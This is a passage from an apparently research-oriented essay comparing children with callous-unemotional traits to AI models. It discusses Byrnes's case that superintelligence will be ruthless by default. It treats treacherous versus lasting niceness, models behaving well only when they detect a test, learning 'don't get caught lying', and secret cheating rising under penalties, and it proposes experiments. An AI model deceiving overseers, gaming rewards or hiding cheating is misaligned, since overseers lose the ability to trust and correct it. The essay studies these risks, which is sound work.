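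Even then, the histories of the child and the model usually differ. Researchers typically make a well-behaved assistant misbehave by fine-tuning it on a few thousand examples and try to correct it soon afterwards, but a seven-year-old with CU traits may have had them for most of his life. The models trained by Tice and colleagues are a closer match because their tendency to choose misaligned actions came from pretraining. However, their post-training did not target that tendency, whereas a treatment for CU traits would target the traits.

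### Lessons from psychopathy and parenthood

*Notes on Psychopathy* makes an older comparison, between AI and adult psychopaths. It describes psychopaths as probably the best example of minds that resist every attempt to change them, and cites a review which concluded that some therapies only made them better manipulators. The argument is that if human minds can be this resistant, an artificial mind could be too.

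This is a reasonable warning that some minds might resist correction, but it is too pessimistic about callousness in general. Children with high CU traits improve in conduct about as much as other children, and boys treated at Mendota committed less violence after release. Even if existing therapies failed, that would show only that they do not work on certain human brains, not how a different kind of system responds to a different kind of training.

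Other writers on AI safety use psychopathy as a list of traits to avoid. They argue that psychopathic adults can work out what another person sees or feels when they try, but don't do it automatically, and that such adults learn normally from reward but poorly from punishment. These writers conclude that developers should build systems that always consider their effect on other people and that learn from both reward and punishment.

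The first recommendation is insufficient because a system can accurately predict people's feelings and use the prediction to exploit them, as Berg and Lulla's altered model shows. The second relies on a weakness that is also common in children who have conduct problems but no callous-unemotional traits.

Parents offer a more hopeful comparison, because they show that a powerful being can care about a weak one. A good father puts his son's interests before his own, although he is far stronger than the boy. Evolution produced parental love by selecting for results, namely children who survived and had children themselves, so selection by results can evidently produce real care. This counts against a doubt held by some people who make the comparison with parents, that reward selects only behaviour and so may produce only good acting in an AI. It does not mean that a particular training run will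 produce real care.

In that argument, the AI is the parent. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* makes humans the parent. It warns that permanent control could lead to competition and resistance. It recommends strict control at first, then more independence as the AI develops. People and AI systems would negotiate its goals.

Parents give children more freedom as they grow, but they usually consider whether a child has earned it. If a girl lies easily, it may be a mistake for her mother to stop checking where she goes at night just because she has turned 15. The Danish study of Functional Family Therapy found that adolescents with high CU traits are hard to supervise, and lying may be the reason. Developers who loosened control on a fixed schedule would run a similar risk, especially if the model behaved well only when it detected a test.

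### Byrnes's argument that ruthlessness is the default

Byrnes takes the comparison with psychopathy furthest. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI), or AI far more capable than people, will be callous unless somebody invents a way to prevent it. He considers today's language models fairly nice on the whole.

Byrnes's argument starts with how an AI could do something very difficult, such as founding a company and running it for years. Random actions would almost never succeed, so something has to select the good ones. He sees only two methods that work in practice. One is imitation, where the AI does what a skilled person would do. The other is consequentialism, where the AI has certain outcomes as goals and searches for actions that bring them about.

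An AI that imitates people picks up ordinary human decency along with human skill, but a consequentialist AI does not, because it searches for ways to reach its goal and will use any that the goal does not rule out. Byrnes argues that reinforcement learning can turn even a good rule like "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". People also pursue goals, but he thinks evolution gave most of them social instincts that make them care about other people's welfare. He sees a sociopath as an example of a goal-seeking mind without those instincts.

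He concludes that superintelligence will be ruthless by default, however it is built. If language models remain mainly imitators, he expects them to fall short of superintelligence and developers to eventually build it with a different, consequentialist method. If developers do make language models superintelligent, he expects them to have done so by making the models more consequentialist.

Byrnes also predicts that if language models kept learning for a very long time, "the influence of pretraining would get diluted away". He imagines millions of them in a sealed box, inventing new sciences over what would be centuries for them. He thinks they would have to decide which new ideas to keep based on results. With each round of learning, more of what they had learned would come from that process.

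*Foom & Doom 2* explains how ordinary fine-tuning might fail to prevent this. Byrnes divides a base model's behaviour into niceness that lasts, niceness that would turn into betrayal given the chance, and behaviour that is grumpy or incoherent. Suppose the shares were 60, 5 and 35 per cent. Training on human approval removes the grumpy or incoherent behaviour, so the other two shares grow to about 92 and 8 per cent. The model now seems much nicer, but the ratio of lasting to treacherous niceness is still 12 to 1. Byrnes expects later training on difficult tasks, which rewards only success, to lower that ratio.

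He also gives a rough estimate of how much today's models owe to pretraining. In his partly invented example, a model has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ of writing a certain difficult proof before any training, 0.1 per cent after pretraining, 1 per cent after training on human or AI preferences, and 30 per cent after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each doubling of the probability is one bit of information, so

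pretraining: log₂(0.001 ÷ 10⁻⁵⁰) ≈ 156 bits

later training: log₂(0.3 ÷ 0.001) ≈ 8 bits

Pretraining supplies about 95 per cent of the bits here, a little less than the 99 per cent Byrnes mentions. But these bits measure skill. Choosing between honest and dishonest uses of that skill takes only one bit if both are equally likely beforehand. Later training could therefore supply little of a model's competence and still decide much of its character, for better or worse.

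Evidence on whether reinforcement learning will come to dominate training is mixed. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimated what share of a fixed computing budget should go to reinforcement learning for the best performance. That share rose from about 20 per cent for models with 50 million weights to about 28 per cent for models with 680 million. In the theoretical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share for reinforcement learning first rose with the budget and then fell, and pretraining always received the most computing. Both papers concern performance, and a stage's influence on character could be much larger or smaller than its share of the computing.

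In the experiment on OpenAI's o3, later copies of the model followed their grader's supposed wishes more closely. This is more direct evidence that reinforcement learning can weaken other influences on a model's choices, but it does not show what happens when developers also train for good character.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that a base model's training data describes many kinds of people but no real superintelligence. If developers use reinforcement learning to make a kind assistant far more capable, the model will have to extrapolate how such a character would act, and people might not want the result, even after careful thought.

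Readers of Byrnes's essay objected that a model which starts by imitating people might keep human-like goals as it becomes better at pursuing them, since people are also consequentialists and most are not ruthless. Byrnes replied that models can imitate a person before and after a month of study, but cannot imitate the learning itself well enough to apply it to an entirely new field. This reply is about what models can do, and leaves open whether a kind character would survive if they could imitate learning that well.

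Developers might help good character survive by training on it throughout. This could become harder over time, because such training relies partly on what pretraining taught. For example, a promise of honesty helps produce honest behaviour because, in human writing, people who make that promise usually keep it. If a model's weights drift far enough from pretraining, the model may lose that association.

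Studies of children with callous-unemotional traits can't settle whether fine-tuning can repair dispositions set early in an AI model, because all of the children have human brains and presumably very few lack social feeling entirely.

Byrnes also says that psychologists who try to teach psychopaths to care only teach them to fake empathy better. That claim is stronger than the evidence on young people supports, since some of them became less callous after treatment, at least by their parents' ratings. His argument for expecting ruthless AI depends on how reinforcement learning works, so whether therapy for psychopathy succeeds has little effect on it.

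### Hypotheses to test on models

None of the three premises is strong enough to justify applying a result about children to models. The child research can still help researchers decide what to test in models, and four of its lessons seem worth trying.

The first is to fit the method to the learner, as PCIT-CU tries to do for children with CU traits. The evidence for this is weak even in children, since PCIT-CU did not clearly outperform standard PCIT. For models, the equivalent would be to fit the correction to the cause of the fault.

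Researchers could give one group of models a fault through pretraining documents and another group the same fault through brief fine-tuning, adjusting the amount of training until both groups misbehaved equally often. They would then correct half of each group with documents about good conduct and half with example answers, using the same number of tokens. If it matters whether the correction is tailored to the fault's origin, the better correction should differ between the two groups. Each combination would need several training runs, because two models can differ by chance.

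The distinction between rewarding good behaviour and only punishing bad behaviour does not carry over directly to models. Many reinforcement learning methods treat a reward and the absence of a punishment as the same thing, because they compare each answer's score with the average for the same question. If a good answer scores 1 and a bad one 0, the average is 0.5, so the good answer counts as +0.5 and the bad one as −0.5. The results are the same if the good answer scores 0 and the bad one −1.

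The outcome may depend on whether training shows the model something better to do. Suppose a model completes a task honestly 30 per cent of the time, cheats openly 50 per cent and cheats secretly 20 per cent. If a penalty eliminates open cheating and the other two keep their relative proportions, honest work rises to 60 per cent, but secret cheating also doubles, to 40 per cent. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning suggests that this danger is real. A test would compare penalties alone, good examples alone and both together, using checks not used in training to look for secret cheating.

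Several treatments in the child trials lost much of their effect within months, so researchers should also follow up after training ends. For a model, follow-up has to mean more training. Researchers could choose a set of ordinary tasks in advance, such as mathematics, programming and customer service, fine-tune the repaired model on each, and measure the fault again every time. They should do the same to a similar model that never had the fault, to avoid mistaking the general effects of further training for a relapse. There is already some evidence that further training can undo a repair in models, since training on mathematics undid refusals that had looked secure.

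A disposition's origin does not show that it is fixed. CU traits are substantially heritable but still change, and Fleming and colleagues describe them as "not immutable". Similarly, a model's fault may be easy to correct even if it came from pretraining, or hard to correct even if it came from fine-tuning. Researchers could test this by finding the smallest correction that reduces each kind of fault to the level of a model that never had it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure could help because it puts prompts, training examples and changes to the weights on the same scale, in kilobytes. If origin determined how fixed a fault was, faults from pretraining should consistently need much larger corrections than those from fine-tuning, even when both began equally severe.
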